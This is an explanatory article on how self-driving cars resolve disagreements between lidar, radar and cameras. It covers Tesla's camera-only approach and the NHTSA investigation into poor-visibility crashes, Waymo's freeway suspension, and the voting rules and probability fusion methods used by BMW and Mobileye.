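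Dolgov gives several examples of this. In a Phoenix dust storm, the camera image showed almost nothing while the lidar picked out a pedestrian at the roadside. In others, people climbed over a concrete barrier onto a road at night, and children chased dogs across an unlit street. PodRocket's *Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov* (2026), a summary of another of his talks, adds a pedestrian behind a city bus, whom the car detected from laser reflections off their feet. The examples establish that lidar sometimes detects people whom cameras miss, but not how often, which the calculation needs, or how many ghosts the lidar reported over the same miles.

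Dolgov also said that the sensor types are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, a part of the software that processes its raw data, and the software then merges the results into a single view. By his account, no sensor simply overrides the others when they disagree, because each adds information all the time. But in another of his examples, sensors did act as backups. A tree branch got stuck on a Waymo, the wipers couldn't remove it, and the car used its remaining sensors to drive back to the depot. The two uses are compatible, but a safety reviewer should distinguish them. If every sensor normally contributes something the others lack, a car that has lost one can still drive, but less well, and should finish its journey cautiously.

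Supporters of cameras can fairly answer some of this by pointing out that people also slow down when glare or fog keeps them from seeing the road. Braking at 8 m/s², a car stops in about 56 m from 30 m/s and in about 6 m from 10 m/s, so a slower car needs to see much less of the road. A camera-only car could also slow down, provided it recognises when it can't see.

### The trade-off inside camera-only software

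Using only cameras removes disagreements between cameras and lidar, but overlapping cameras can still disagree, as can successive video frames. More importantly, engineers still have to choose how confident the software must be before the car brakes. In the example above, a threshold of 1.5 gave equal rates of missed detections and false alarms. Raising it to 2.5 cuts false alarms to 0.6 per cent, but the car then misses 31 per cent of obstacles. Lowering it to 0.5 has the opposite effect. A second sensor would provide evidence that could make choosing the threshold easier.

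The choice also becomes harder to inspect. Miller describes Tesla's software as a neural network that turns images into driving commands, so engineers can't be certain why the car braked. In such a network, the balance between the two errors may come from the training data and from how training penalises each mistake, with no single threshold for a reviewer to check.

NHTSA asked Tesla about this trade-off in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July. It told Tesla to list its software changes since April 2023 that reduced false-positive braking in poor visibility. For each change, NHTSA wants the counts of correct and false detections and any accompanying rise in missed ones. Alongside Musk's question about which sensor wins, there is the question of how many real obstacles Tesla was willing to miss to avoid braking for ones that weren't there. Drivers had also complained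 about needless braking, but NHTSA closed its separate investigation into that braking on the day of the letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

### The US investigation into poor visibility

The letter is part of NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), one of Tesla's Level 2 systems. The agency opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, in Arizona in November 2023, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old woman. Landymore reports in *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety* that she had stepped out of her car to help direct traffic around an earlier crash, and that the setting sun had partly blinded the Tesla's camera.

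NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains why the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency is looking at six more incidents. When Tesla moved to cameras alone in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

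A camera-only car has to use an image to judge whether that same image is good enough. In the numerical example, glare lowered the average score of a blocked stretch from 3 to 1. If the software doesn't detect the glare and keeps its threshold at 1.5, the car misses 69 per cent of obstacles, and most of those stretches look like empty road to the software. A second kind of sensor could expose the problem, as Wood and colleagues recommended. Tesla gave up that check when it removed the radar.

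Tesla began work on an update to improve the camera's own warning on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal Arizona crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also announced a technique called direct photon counting, which is meant to counter glare. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for the tests behind that technique. It also asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime.

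Another request concerns a document that Tesla already handed over, titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and wants the emails, test records and technical reports behind it. The letter doesn't describe the document's contents, so outsiders can't tell from the title whether it describes crashes that radar prevented or something more modest.

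An extra sensor helps only if the car acts on its data, so radar would not necessarily have prevented the nine crashes. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot, the company's simpler driver assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorries crossing Florida highways, and both drivers died. Miller rightly presents these as failures of the camera software, but Tesla was still fitting radar in those years. A lorry crossing the road has little speed along the lane, so the software may have discarded its radar return along with those from bridges.

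None of these filings reports a recall or a finding of defect. An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA seeks a recall or closes the case, as Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) partly explains. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September, including those on the radar document and on the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections.

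### The claim about freeways

In August 2025, Musk wrote that sensor contention is why "Waymos can't drive on highways". Waymo was already testing its cars on freeways, though without paying passengers, and accounts differ on whether an employee sat behind the wheel. Tesla's own robotaxis didn't use freeways without an employee supervising either. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and later offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Contrary to Musk's claim, its cars, which have three kinds of sensor, drove on freeways for a year.

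Waymo has since suspended freeway rides in every market after a ban in California, although it continues testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic in San Francisco the next day. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Similar incidents had occurred in May. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. According to Potter, in *Waymo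 Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California in 2026.

These incidents are weak evidence for either side. The department has not attributed them to a disagreement between sensors. A car that tries to drive around patrol cars has presumably detected them but failed to recognise why they were there. The same may be true of the work zones, where a car has to interpret cones, signs and barriers as a closed road. These look like failures of interpretation, which more lidar would not fix and a camera-only car could make just as easily. Still, a company whose cars can't reliably recognise a closed lane has not yet shown that they can drive safely on freeways, whatever sensors they use.

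### Why the fleet records don't settle it

Waymo and Tesla have very different safety records, but the companies differ in more than their sensors. By August 2026, Waymo had logged about 220 million miles with no one at the wheel, and Tesla had logged 380,000. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* presents the larger figure as proof that driverless service at scale requires several kinds of sensor. The article also describes detailed maps that help the car in poor visibility, and a separate safety system that checks every planned path and can reject it. Either could account for part of Waymo's results, so the mileage alone can't show how much the lidar contributed.

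Tesla's driverless mileage is too small to show much either way. Miller cites Tesla's estimate that an average US driver has a major collision about every 505,000 miles. At that rate, a car as safe as the average driver would have a 47 per cent chance of covering 380,000 miles without a major collision. Tesla has far more data from supervised FSD, but those figures measure the car and its driver together, and the driver may brake for obstacles that the cameras miss.

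The published records also have gaps. Citing a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey accused Tesla in a June letter of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that redactions in the federal crash records limit what the public can learn. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of poor-visibility crashes. Readers often can't find out whether a camera missed an obstacle or the car detected it but failed to brake.

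A better comparison would keep the company, the roads and most of the software the same and change only the sensors. Waymo has done something like this in training. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, the company's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This is more direct evidence than the mileage, although Axios gives no figures. Waymo also designed its system around all three, so a network built for cameras from the start might lose less visibility without the other sensors. Better visibility doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes, and Axios concludes that Waymo's experience doesn't settle the debate.

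Tesla may have the closest thing to a controlled test, because its cars ran with radar and then without it. NHTSA asked the company for any validation work in poor visibility from before or after the 2021 change, with answers due on 23 September. If Tesla measured missed detections and false alarms on both versions in the same fog and glare, those results would be better evidence on Musk's claim about radar than anything now public. Tesla can ask the agency to keep them confidential.

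## Choosing how many sensors must agree before the car brakes

When three sensors disagree about whether the road is blocked, the simplest response is to count their reports. Under the any-one rule (1oo3, for "one out of three"), the car brakes if at least one sensor reports an obstacle. The majority rule (2oo3) requires at least two reports, and the unanimity rule (3oo3) requires all three. With the same three sensors, the any-one rule can make missed obstacles very rare, while the unanimity rule can make unnecessary braking very rare.

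### How the errors combine

Suppose that at each decision a channel misses a real obstacle with probability m and reports an obstacle on a clear road with probability f. Suppose also that the channels err independently, which is untrue if fog blinds two of them at once.

Under the any-one rule, the car misses an obstacle only if all three channels miss it, which has probability m³. On a clear road, the car brakes unless all three channels correctly report the road clear, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)³, or about 3f when f is small.

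Requiring all three channels to agree reverses these results. A miss by any one channel keeps the car from braking, so the car fails to brake for an obstacle with probability 1 − (1 − m)³, or about 3m. It brakes for a ghost only if all three channels report one, which happens with probability f³.

The majority rule fails when at least two channels err. Three pairs of channels can miss an obstacle that the remaining channel detects, each with probability m²(1 − m). All three channels miss it with probability m³. The total probability of a miss is 3m²(1 − m) + m³ = 3m² − 2m³. The formula for false alarms is the same, with f in place of m.

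If each channel is wrong once in a thousand decisions in each direction, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Chance of missing a real obstacle | Chance of braking on a clear road |
|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Any-one | 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Majority | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unanimity | 3 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |

Compared with a single channel, the any-one rule makes missed obstacles a million times rarer but triples the false alarms. Mobileye gives the same factor of three in a January 2025 presentation, where it calls the any-one rule the "worst-case" option. The majority rule makes both errors about 300 times rarer, because no single channel's mistake can decide whether the car brakes. Werling and colleagues call it "often a suitable compromise" for this reason.

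### What each rule demands of a channel

The table gives errors per decision. Obstacles are rare, but the car has to decide constantly whether to brake. If it makes one independent decision a second, or 3,600 an hour, it would stop needlessly about 11 times an hour under the any-one rule and once in 93 hours under the majority rule. Even the majority rule's rate is far above the rough limit calculated earlier, one needless emergency stop in 20,000 hours. The majority rule's three misses in a million also exceed BMW's example limit of one in two million for a blocked lane.

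An engineer can turn the formulas round and ask how good each channel must be for the car to meet both limits.

| Rule | Each channel may miss | Each channel may raise a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any-one | 1 obstacle in 126 | once in 60,000 hours |
| Majority | 1 obstacle in 2,450 | once in 4 hours |
| Unanimity | 1 obstacle in 6 million | 9 times an hour |

Under the any-one rule, no other channel can cancel a ghost, so each channel's false-alarm rate must be a third of the limit for the whole car. Under the unanimity rule, no other channel can make up for a miss, so each channel's miss rate must be a third of the car's limit. Only the majority rule requires false-alarm and miss rates that a test programme could plausibly check. Those rates are optimistic, though, because when one channel's ghost lasts several seconds, another channel has more time to produce one too.

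An engineer can also adjust the channels' thresholds to suit the voting rule. In the earlier example, a camera with a threshold of 1.5 missed 6.7 per cent of obstacles and falsely detected one in 6.7 per cent of empty stretches. Three such channels under the majority rule miss 1.3 per cent of obstacles and brake for 1.3 per cent of empty stretches. Under the any-one rule, they would brake for 19 per cent of empty stretches. But if the engineer raises every channel's threshold to 2.4, the any-one rule misses 2.1 per cent of obstacles and brakes for 2.4 per cent of empty stretches, which is not much worse than the majority rule.

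Each channel on its own now misses 27 per cent of obstacles. A car can therefore follow the any-one rule and still ignore a good deal of evidence, because the channels discard it before their votes are counted. To judge how cautious a car is, a reviewer needs to know the channels' thresholds as well as the rule.

### BMW's estimate from 1,000 pedestrians

Real channels differ in quality. If their chances of missing an obstacle are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the majority rule misses it with probability

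p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

Werling and colleagues apply this to a camera, a lidar and a radar in the same 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. A channel fails if it detects the pedestrian too late for the car to stop. One channel never fails, one fails once and one fails twice.

The first channel might have failed in the next encounter, so the engineers estimate each channel's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2). This formula follows from treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the trials and updating on the results. The estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The three products of pairs add up to (2 + 3 + 6)/1002², or 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the last term is too small to matter. The car would miss about one pedestrian in 91,000.

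BMW would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate by testing only the finished car. Testing the channels separately takes a hundredth as many encounters. With the same three channels, a car that brakes when any one of them detects a pedestrian would miss about six pedestrians in a billion, while a car that brakes only when all three agree would miss about six in a thousand.

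Elsewhere in the paper, the engineers recreate the blocked lane 1,000 times on a test track and record the same counts of 0, 1 and 2 failures. (That passage misprints the resulting probabilities as ten times too small.) The majority rule again gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, which is 22 times the limit for that hazard. Even if no channel had failed, 1,000 trials would have given an estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, six times the limit. Meeting the limit would take about 2,450 trials without a failure in any channel, compared with two million for a test of the whole car. This saving depends on the channels failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a "first analysis".

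### The architecture BMW published

In the design for the blocked lane, the radar, camera and lidar channels each track the position and speed of objects. Each one checks whether an object in the car's lane is closer than a safe distance, which grows with speed and includes margins for delays and for errors in perception and braking. If so, the channel requests an emergency stop. A voter applies the brakes when at least two channels request a stop.

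The voter counts requests to brake without checking whether the channels have detected the same object. This avoids the difficult problem of matching detections when the sensors are slightly misaligned, but two false detections in different places also count as two requests.

In Werling and colleagues' design, a Comfort Channel handles ordinary driving. A component called the Arbiter lets the voter override the Comfort Channel only when that channel doesn't respond strongly enough. Because the voter ignores passenger comfort, it is simple enough for engineers to run every line and branch of its code in tests. The Comfort Channel is more complicated, but it carries no safety-critical responsibility.

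BMW's production system, the Personal Pilot L3, uses a slightly more complicated version. Its Comfort Channel merges data from all the sensors and also takes safety constraints into account. If the car violates constraints computed from two or more of the individual channels, the system switches to a safe fallback path.

In this design, an object that only the lidar detects can't trigger an emergency stop. The Comfort Channel may still slow the car for it, because its merged data include the lidar's. That shouldn't count in the design's favor, since BMW's safety argument doesn't depend on the Comfort Channel reacting to anything. The voter also can't cancel braking that the Comfort Channel has started, so the vote protects only against the voter's own false alarms.

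Redundancy also does not let BMW develop each channel to a lower standard. ISO 26262 permits that only if each channel meets the safety requirement by itself, and none of BMW's channels can, because each sometimes misses an obstacle.

### Why the rule also sets the braking distance

Three channels rarely detect an obstacle at the same moment, so the rule also determines when the car starts to brake. In BMW's model, a channel requests braking once it has detected the obstacle and the obstacle is within the safe distance. The car brakes at the first request under the any-one rule, at the second under the majority rule and at the third under the unanimity rule.

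Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 7 m/s², the rate in BMW's model, after a half-second delay. It needs 79 m to stop. All three sensors detect an object ahead, the lidar at 120 m, the radar at 70 m and the camera at 50 m. Under the any-one rule, the lidar's detection lets the car act at 79 m and just stop in time. Under the majority rule, the car waits for the radar until 70 m and hits the object at about 11 m/s. Under the unanimity rule, it waits for the camera until 50 m and hits the object at about 20 m/s.

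At 60 km/h, the top speed of BMW's system, the same car needs only 28 m to stop. All three channels have detected the object by the time it is that close, so the three rules give the same result. Lower speed makes it safer to require more channels to agree, because the slowest one has time to detect the object before the car must brake.

When Werling and colleagues simulated the blocked lane with majority voting, the risk of a severe or fatal injury was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, roughly seven times the rate their example used for human drivers across all hazards. Most of the risk came from higher speeds, where the channels detected the obstacle later and the car needed longer to stop.

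Removing the filter that ignores brief changes in each channel's sensor readings would have removed most of the delay, but the engineers kept it because without it the car would too often brake for objects that weren't there. They also rejected a lower top speed for the whole system, since drivers could then have used it much less. Fleet data showed that the blocking cars came from congested neighbouring lanes, so the engineers capped how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. That brought the risk within the limit without changing the voting rule.

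### Mobileye's two channels

In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that a car should follow the majority of three sensing systems. In 2020 Mobileye was building two, which it described in *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*. One uses only cameras, and the other uses radar and lidar. Each builds its own complete model of the surroundings, and the company tested each in a separate fleet that carried only that system's sensors. In the finished car, the camera system would be the main one and the other a backup.

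The post contrasts this with the common practice of merging data from all the sensors into one model, where each sensor may supply something the others lack and none can drive the car alone. It also claims that validating the channels takes tens of thousands of hours of driving instead of millions. On a separate page about its safety method, Mobileye says that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two channels' chances, so if each misses one object in a thousand, both miss the same object only once in a million.

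The product of the two channels' miss rates is the car's own miss rate only if the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle. This any-one rule doubles the false alarms to two in a thousand. If the car brakes only when both channels agree, it misses two obstacles in a thousand, and its false-alarm rate is the product of the channels' false-alarm rates. A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two channels because the vote is always tied.

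The 2020 post compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment. A phone's owner can see which one has crashed and use the other, but a channel that has missed an object still reports a clear road, so the two channels' reports alone don't reveal which is wrong. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) raises this question about two redundant channels, and notes that the safety reports General Motors and Waymo had published by then gave little detail on how their cars resolve such inconsistencies.

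In their own proposal, a nominal channel drives, and a simpler second channel, the safety supervisor, takes over if the nominal channel has a critical error. The supervisor must be able to do more than stop, because stopping at once may be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. It should take over whenever this is necessary, but not otherwise.

That last requirement again involves a trade-off between missed detections and false alarms. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares several architectures of this kind, lists sensitivity to false alarms as a weakness of designs in which a single safety channel can trigger the switch to a fallback. These designs behave like the any-one rule because either channel can interrupt the drive. The paper finds that a variant that merges the areas each channel classifies as free of obstacles is less sensitive. However, engineers may end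 up developing that variant's two channels together, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

### From majority voting to Primary-Guardian-Fallback

By 2024 Mobileye was again describing a vote among three sensors. In the presentation *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Shashua, the company's chief executive, and Shalev-Schwartz, its chief technology officer, consider a car following another while its camera, radar and lidar disagree about whether to brake hard. They choose majority rule. If each sensor errs with a small probability ε, the vote errs with a probability proportional to ε², in line with the 3m² above.

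They also argue against feeding all the sensors into one large network and training it as a whole. In their simplified model, the network has to learn whether the answer is +1 or −1. The radar and lidar signals each give the answer directly, with a small error rate ε. The camera signal gives it only as the product of three numbers, which takes much longer to learn. The network soon learns to copy the radar and lidar, and after that it can improve only on the rare examples where those two disagree. Learning to use the camera therefore takes about 1/ε times as long as it would with the camera alone, or a thousand times as long if ε is one in a thousand.

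Training a separate network for each sensor and then taking a vote avoids the delay. Training each sensor's part of a single network separately before joining the parts may also help. The model shows that joint training is slow under these assumptions, but real networks may not have the same problem.

Voting requires that different systems be able to give the same answer, as they can when deciding whether to brake. But three systems that each predict the course of the lane may give three different curves, leaving no majority. Averaging the curves can be worse than choosing any one of them. Where a road forks, for example, one system may predict the left branch and another the right, and the average runs into the barrier between them.

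For a single quantity, such as the distance at which to start braking, the car can use the middle of three values, as BMW's voter in effect does. This works less well for a curve along the road, because the middle value may come from one system near the car and from another further ahead, and the resulting curve may cross from one lane into the next.

Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme gives three systems different roles. The Primary and the Fallback each predict where the lane runs, and the Guardian only checks whether the Primary's prediction is valid. If the Guardian accepts that prediction, the car uses it. Otherwise, the car uses the Fallback's.

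| Primary's prediction | Guardian's verdict | The car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts (right) | Primary | Right |
| Right | Rejects (wrong) | Fallback | Wrong only if the Fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Rejects (right) | Fallback | Wrong only if the Fallback is wrong |
| Wrong | Accepts (wrong) | Primary | Wrong |

Every failure in the table requires at least two systems to be wrong. If the Primary, Guardian and Fallback err independently with probabilities p, g and b, the car errs with probability pg + pb + gb − 2pgb, the same as under the majority rule. If each system is wrong one time in a thousand, the car again errs about three times in a million.

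For a yes-or-no question, the Primary-Guardian-Fallback scheme gives the same result as a majority vote. Mobileye gives the example of a camera as Primary, a radar as Guardian and a lidar as Fallback. If the camera and radar agree about braking, the car follows their shared answer. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them and so forms a majority.

The January 2025 presentation describes how Mobileye applies the scheme. For lanes, the Primary is a network that combines camera images with a map, the Guardian is a separate network trained to determine whether a lane is valid, and the Fallback is a third network that predicts the car's path directly. For traffic lights, the Guardian is a network that outputs only "stop" or "go". These systems may rely on the same camera, so they differ mainly in method, and the case for their independence is weaker than it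 would be with three kinds of sensor.

For physical objects, the Primary is a network that merges the results of all the subsystems. The Guardian checks each sensor separately for a breach of the safe distances in RSS, the company's driving rules, and follows the majority. If two of the three sensors indicate a breach, the Fallback applies "minimal braking", presumably the least that RSS requires. In other cases, the Fallback hands over to a network that turns images directly into driving commands.

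This scheme is close to BMW's production design, as Werling and colleagues point out. The car normally drives using a merged view of all its sensors, but a majority of individual sensors can overrule that view when the car gets too close to something. As described, the Guardian's check wouldn't catch a Primary that brakes for an object that isn't there, because needless braking doesn't bring the car too close to anything ahead. The scheme's symmetrical formula is therefore of little use for estimating needless braking unless the Guardian also rejects braking that has no cause.

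Techtime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla* reports that Mobileye plans to run its own robotaxis using this general approach, in which independent sensing systems check one another. Their driving record could eventually show how often the vote is wrong, if Mobileye publishes the sensor disagreements as well as the crashes.

### When a correct sensor loses the vote

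Under the majority rule, unlike the strict safety-first rule, the car makes no emergency stop if only the lidar detects a pedestrian and the other two channels show a clear road, even if the lidar is right. In the Phoenix dust storm that Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov described, the lidar detected a pedestrian whom the camera barely showed. Under a majority rule, the car's reaction would have depended on whether the radar also detected the pedestrian.

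A blinded channel makes this worse if it keeps voting. Suppose dust hides everything from the camera, and its software reports a clear road instead of a fault. The lidar and radar still miss one obstacle in a thousand each. Under the majority rule, the car now brakes only if both of them report the obstacle, so its chance of a miss rises from three in a million to two in a thousand. Under the any-one rule, it would be one in a million.

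If the software does recognise that the camera is blind, it can remove the camera from the vote. The two remaining channels can tie, so the car needs a rule for this case as well. BMW's example system avoids the problem because Werling and colleagues assume that it monitors extreme weather and component failures and responds by handing over to the driver or carrying out a minimal risk manoeuvre, the controlled stop a car makes when it can no longer drive safely. It also doesn't operate in rain. A driverless taxi that has to work through a dust storm can't rely on those responses or on staying out of bad weather.

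*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design that departs further from the safety-first rule. Its voter compares the outputs of several perception models and excludes any that deviate strongly, so their data never reach the merged description of the road. A separate path that uses no machine learning serves as a fallback. This protects the car from a faulty model, but if the excluded model was the only one that detected a pedestrian, the main path won't register the pedestrian. In BMW's design, the Comfort Channel still has the outvoted sensor's data.

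The departure from the formula matters most when the vote misses the same obstacle every time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a system should fail no more often than human drivers and should also eliminate unreasonable risks. Mobileye's 2025 presentation gives a baby lying on the road as an example of an unreasonable risk, because a failure to react would be easy to reproduce on a test track. This situation is so rare that it would hardly affect an average failure rate. But if two of the three channels regularly overlook low, still objects, a majority vote will fail here nearly every time, whatever the formula predicts for obstacles in general.

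One remedy is to improve the sensors so that a second one detects the object. In a carmaker's tests of Mobileye's new imaging radar, the radar detected a dummy lying on an open road at 181 to 214 m, against a requirement of 130 m. Near a guard rail, the distance fell to between 136 and 143 m. Such a radar can supply the second detection that an older radar that discarded returns from stationary objects could not.

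### Which rule suits which car

The quality of the channels matters most. The earlier car makes one decision a second and meets one real obstacle every 50 hours, and each of its channels errs once in a thousand decisions. Changing from the majority rule to the any-one rule would add about 11 needless stops an hour and prevent one missed obstacle every 17 million hours. That is about 180 million needless stops for each miss avoided, which no plausible ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a needless stop would justify.

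Now suppose the channels miss one obstacle in ten, as they might in poor light, but each raises a false alarm only once in 300 hours. The majority rule misses 2.8 per cent of obstacles and the any-one rule 0.1 per cent. The any-one rule adds a needless stop every 100 hours and avoids a miss about every 1,850 hours, or fewer than 20 needless stops for each miss avoided. If a collision is 100 times as bad as a needless stop, the any-one rule is now better. It suits channels that often miss obstacles but rarely raise false alarms.

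The number of channels also limits the choice. With two, the engineer has to accept either more false alarms or more misses, or design a way to break ties. With four independent channels, the car can brake when any two report an obstacle, so it misses one only when at least three channels do. If each channel errs one time in a thousand, that happens about four times in a billion, and false alarms occur about six times in a million. The car then misses almost as few obstacles as under the any-one rule, with only twice as many false alarms as under the majority rule. The extra channel must be independent of the others, though. Mobileye detects vehicles both by recognising their appearance and by triangulating between cameras, but both methods use the same cameras and will fail in the same glare.

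Speed and the traffic behind matter too, because a needless stop does less harm when the car is slow or alone on the road. At 10 m/s, the driver behind in the earlier example needs a gap of about 17 m instead of 64 m. A slow shuttle on a private road with nothing behind it can use the any-one rule even with mediocre sensors, because a false alarm delays its passengers by only a few seconds. A car in dense motorway traffic usually needs a second sensor to agree before it makes an emergency stop.

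Low speed alone doesn't determine how many sensors should have to agree. BMW's system is slow, but it operates in traffic jams, where the next car may be only a few metres behind, and BMW chose the majority rule. A robotaxi that uses both city streets and motorways may need a different rule for each, and its engineers then have to test both rules and the transition between them.

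## Combining the evidence without hiding the conflict

A vote takes only a yes or a no from each channel, so a lidar detection that barely passes its threshold counts as much as one with hundreds of points on a solid object. Many systems instead merge a probability from each sensor into a single probability. This accounts for the strength of the evidence, but the merged number no longer shows whether the sensors agreed.

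### The occupancy grid

Engineers often merge the probabilities in an occupancy grid, a map that divides the road into small cells and stores the estimated probability that each one is occupied. A value of 0 means the cell is free, 1 means it is occupied, and 0.5 means nothing is known about it. The planning software then compares each cell's value with a threshold to decide whether the car may drive there.

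Suppose that for one cell in the lane ahead the lidar gives 0.9, the camera 0.1 and the radar 0.5. Schumann, Wodtko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning*, give two standard ways to merge such values. One multiplies the three probabilities that the cell is empty and subtracts the product from 1:

1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 0.045 = 0.955.

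A second method takes the highest probability, 0.9. A third multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 9 for the lidar, 1/9 for the camera and 1 for the radar. The product is 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

| Lidar, camera, radar | 1 − Π(1 − p) | Maximum | Odds multiplied, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
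| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The first two formulas follow the safety-first rule because their result can never fall below the highest single value. The product formula goes further than the rule requires. If the lidar gives 0.9 and the camera gives 0.1, the result is 0.91, even though the camera's value is evidence that the cell is empty. Three sensors with no information, each reporting 0.5, together produce 0.875, which most thresholds would class as an obstacle. Seven readings of 0.1 together produce 0.52. An engineer who uses this formula has to leave out any sensor without a view of the cell, or the grid will fill with false obstacles.

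The product formula is correct when the probabilities concern separate, independent things, but not when they come from three measurements of the same object. For example, if the lidar gave the chance of a pedestrian in the cell and the radar gave the chance of a motorcycle, the formula would give the chance that at least one of them was there.

Multiplying the odds is the right calculation for that case, provided the sensors err independently. It is Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, and the even prior means that the cell was as likely to be occupied as free before any sensor measured it. But most of the road is empty, and if only one cell in 10,000 is occupied, the three readings in the example leave the probability of occupation at 0.01 per cent. With the harms of 100 and 1 used earlier, the car should brake above about 1 per cent, so it would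 brake with the even prior and drive on with the realistic one. The even prior therefore makes the car much more cautious, and a reviewer who looks only at the fusion formula may not notice this.

Odds also grow too quickly when errors repeat. If spray produces a lidar value of 0.9 in three successive sweeps and the software treats the sweeps as independent, the combined probability reaches 99.9 per cent.

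### What the merged number leaves out

A maximum of 0.9 could come from three sensors that agree or from one that the other two contradict. A result of about 0.955 could also come from two sensors that each gave 0.79. With multiplied odds, the cell in the example gets 0.5, the same value as a cell that no sensor has measured. In all three cases, the information about the conflict is "irretrievably lost", as Schumann and colleagues put it.

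The planner could use a record of sensor disagreement about a cell 120 m ahead to slow the car gently while the next few sweeps come in. If it had only the combined value of 0.955, it would have no basis for treating the cell differently from the back of a lorry. Diagnostic software could use the record too, because a sensor that contradicts its neighbours along one whole side of the car has probably moved on its mounting.

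### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Evidential methods keep evidence for an obstacle separate from evidence against it. One such method, Dempster-Shafer theory, dates from the 1960s and 1970s. Schumann and colleagues use Subjective Logic, a newer, related framework. Each cell holds a belief b that it is occupied, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also has a base rate a, the probability of occupancy to assume without any evidence. When the software needs a single probability, it computes P = b + a × u.

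The three numbers are easiest to understand as counts. If r pieces of evidence favour an obstacle and s count against it, then

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

Suppose the lidar has eight pieces of evidence for an obstacle. Its belief is 0.8, its uncertainty is 0.2 and, with a base rate of 0.5, its probability of an obstacle is 0.9. A camera with eight pieces of evidence against an obstacle gives a probability of 0.1, and a radar with no evidence either way gives 0.5, which matches the three readings in the example. The usual way to merge them, cumulative fusion, adds the evidence, giving eight pieces for and eight against.

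Schumann and colleagues sort the merged cells into four classes. A cell is unknown if its uncertainty is above 0.3. Otherwise it is free if P is at most 0.2, occupied if P is at least 0.8, and in conflict if P is in between.

| Evidence for and against | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | P | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Unknown |
| 8 and 8 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.5 | Conflict |
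| 16 and 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.94 | Occupied |
| 8 and 40 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.18 | Free |

The first two rows have the same probability, so only the uncertainty distinguishes a cell that no sensor has measured from one that two sensors have measured with opposite results.

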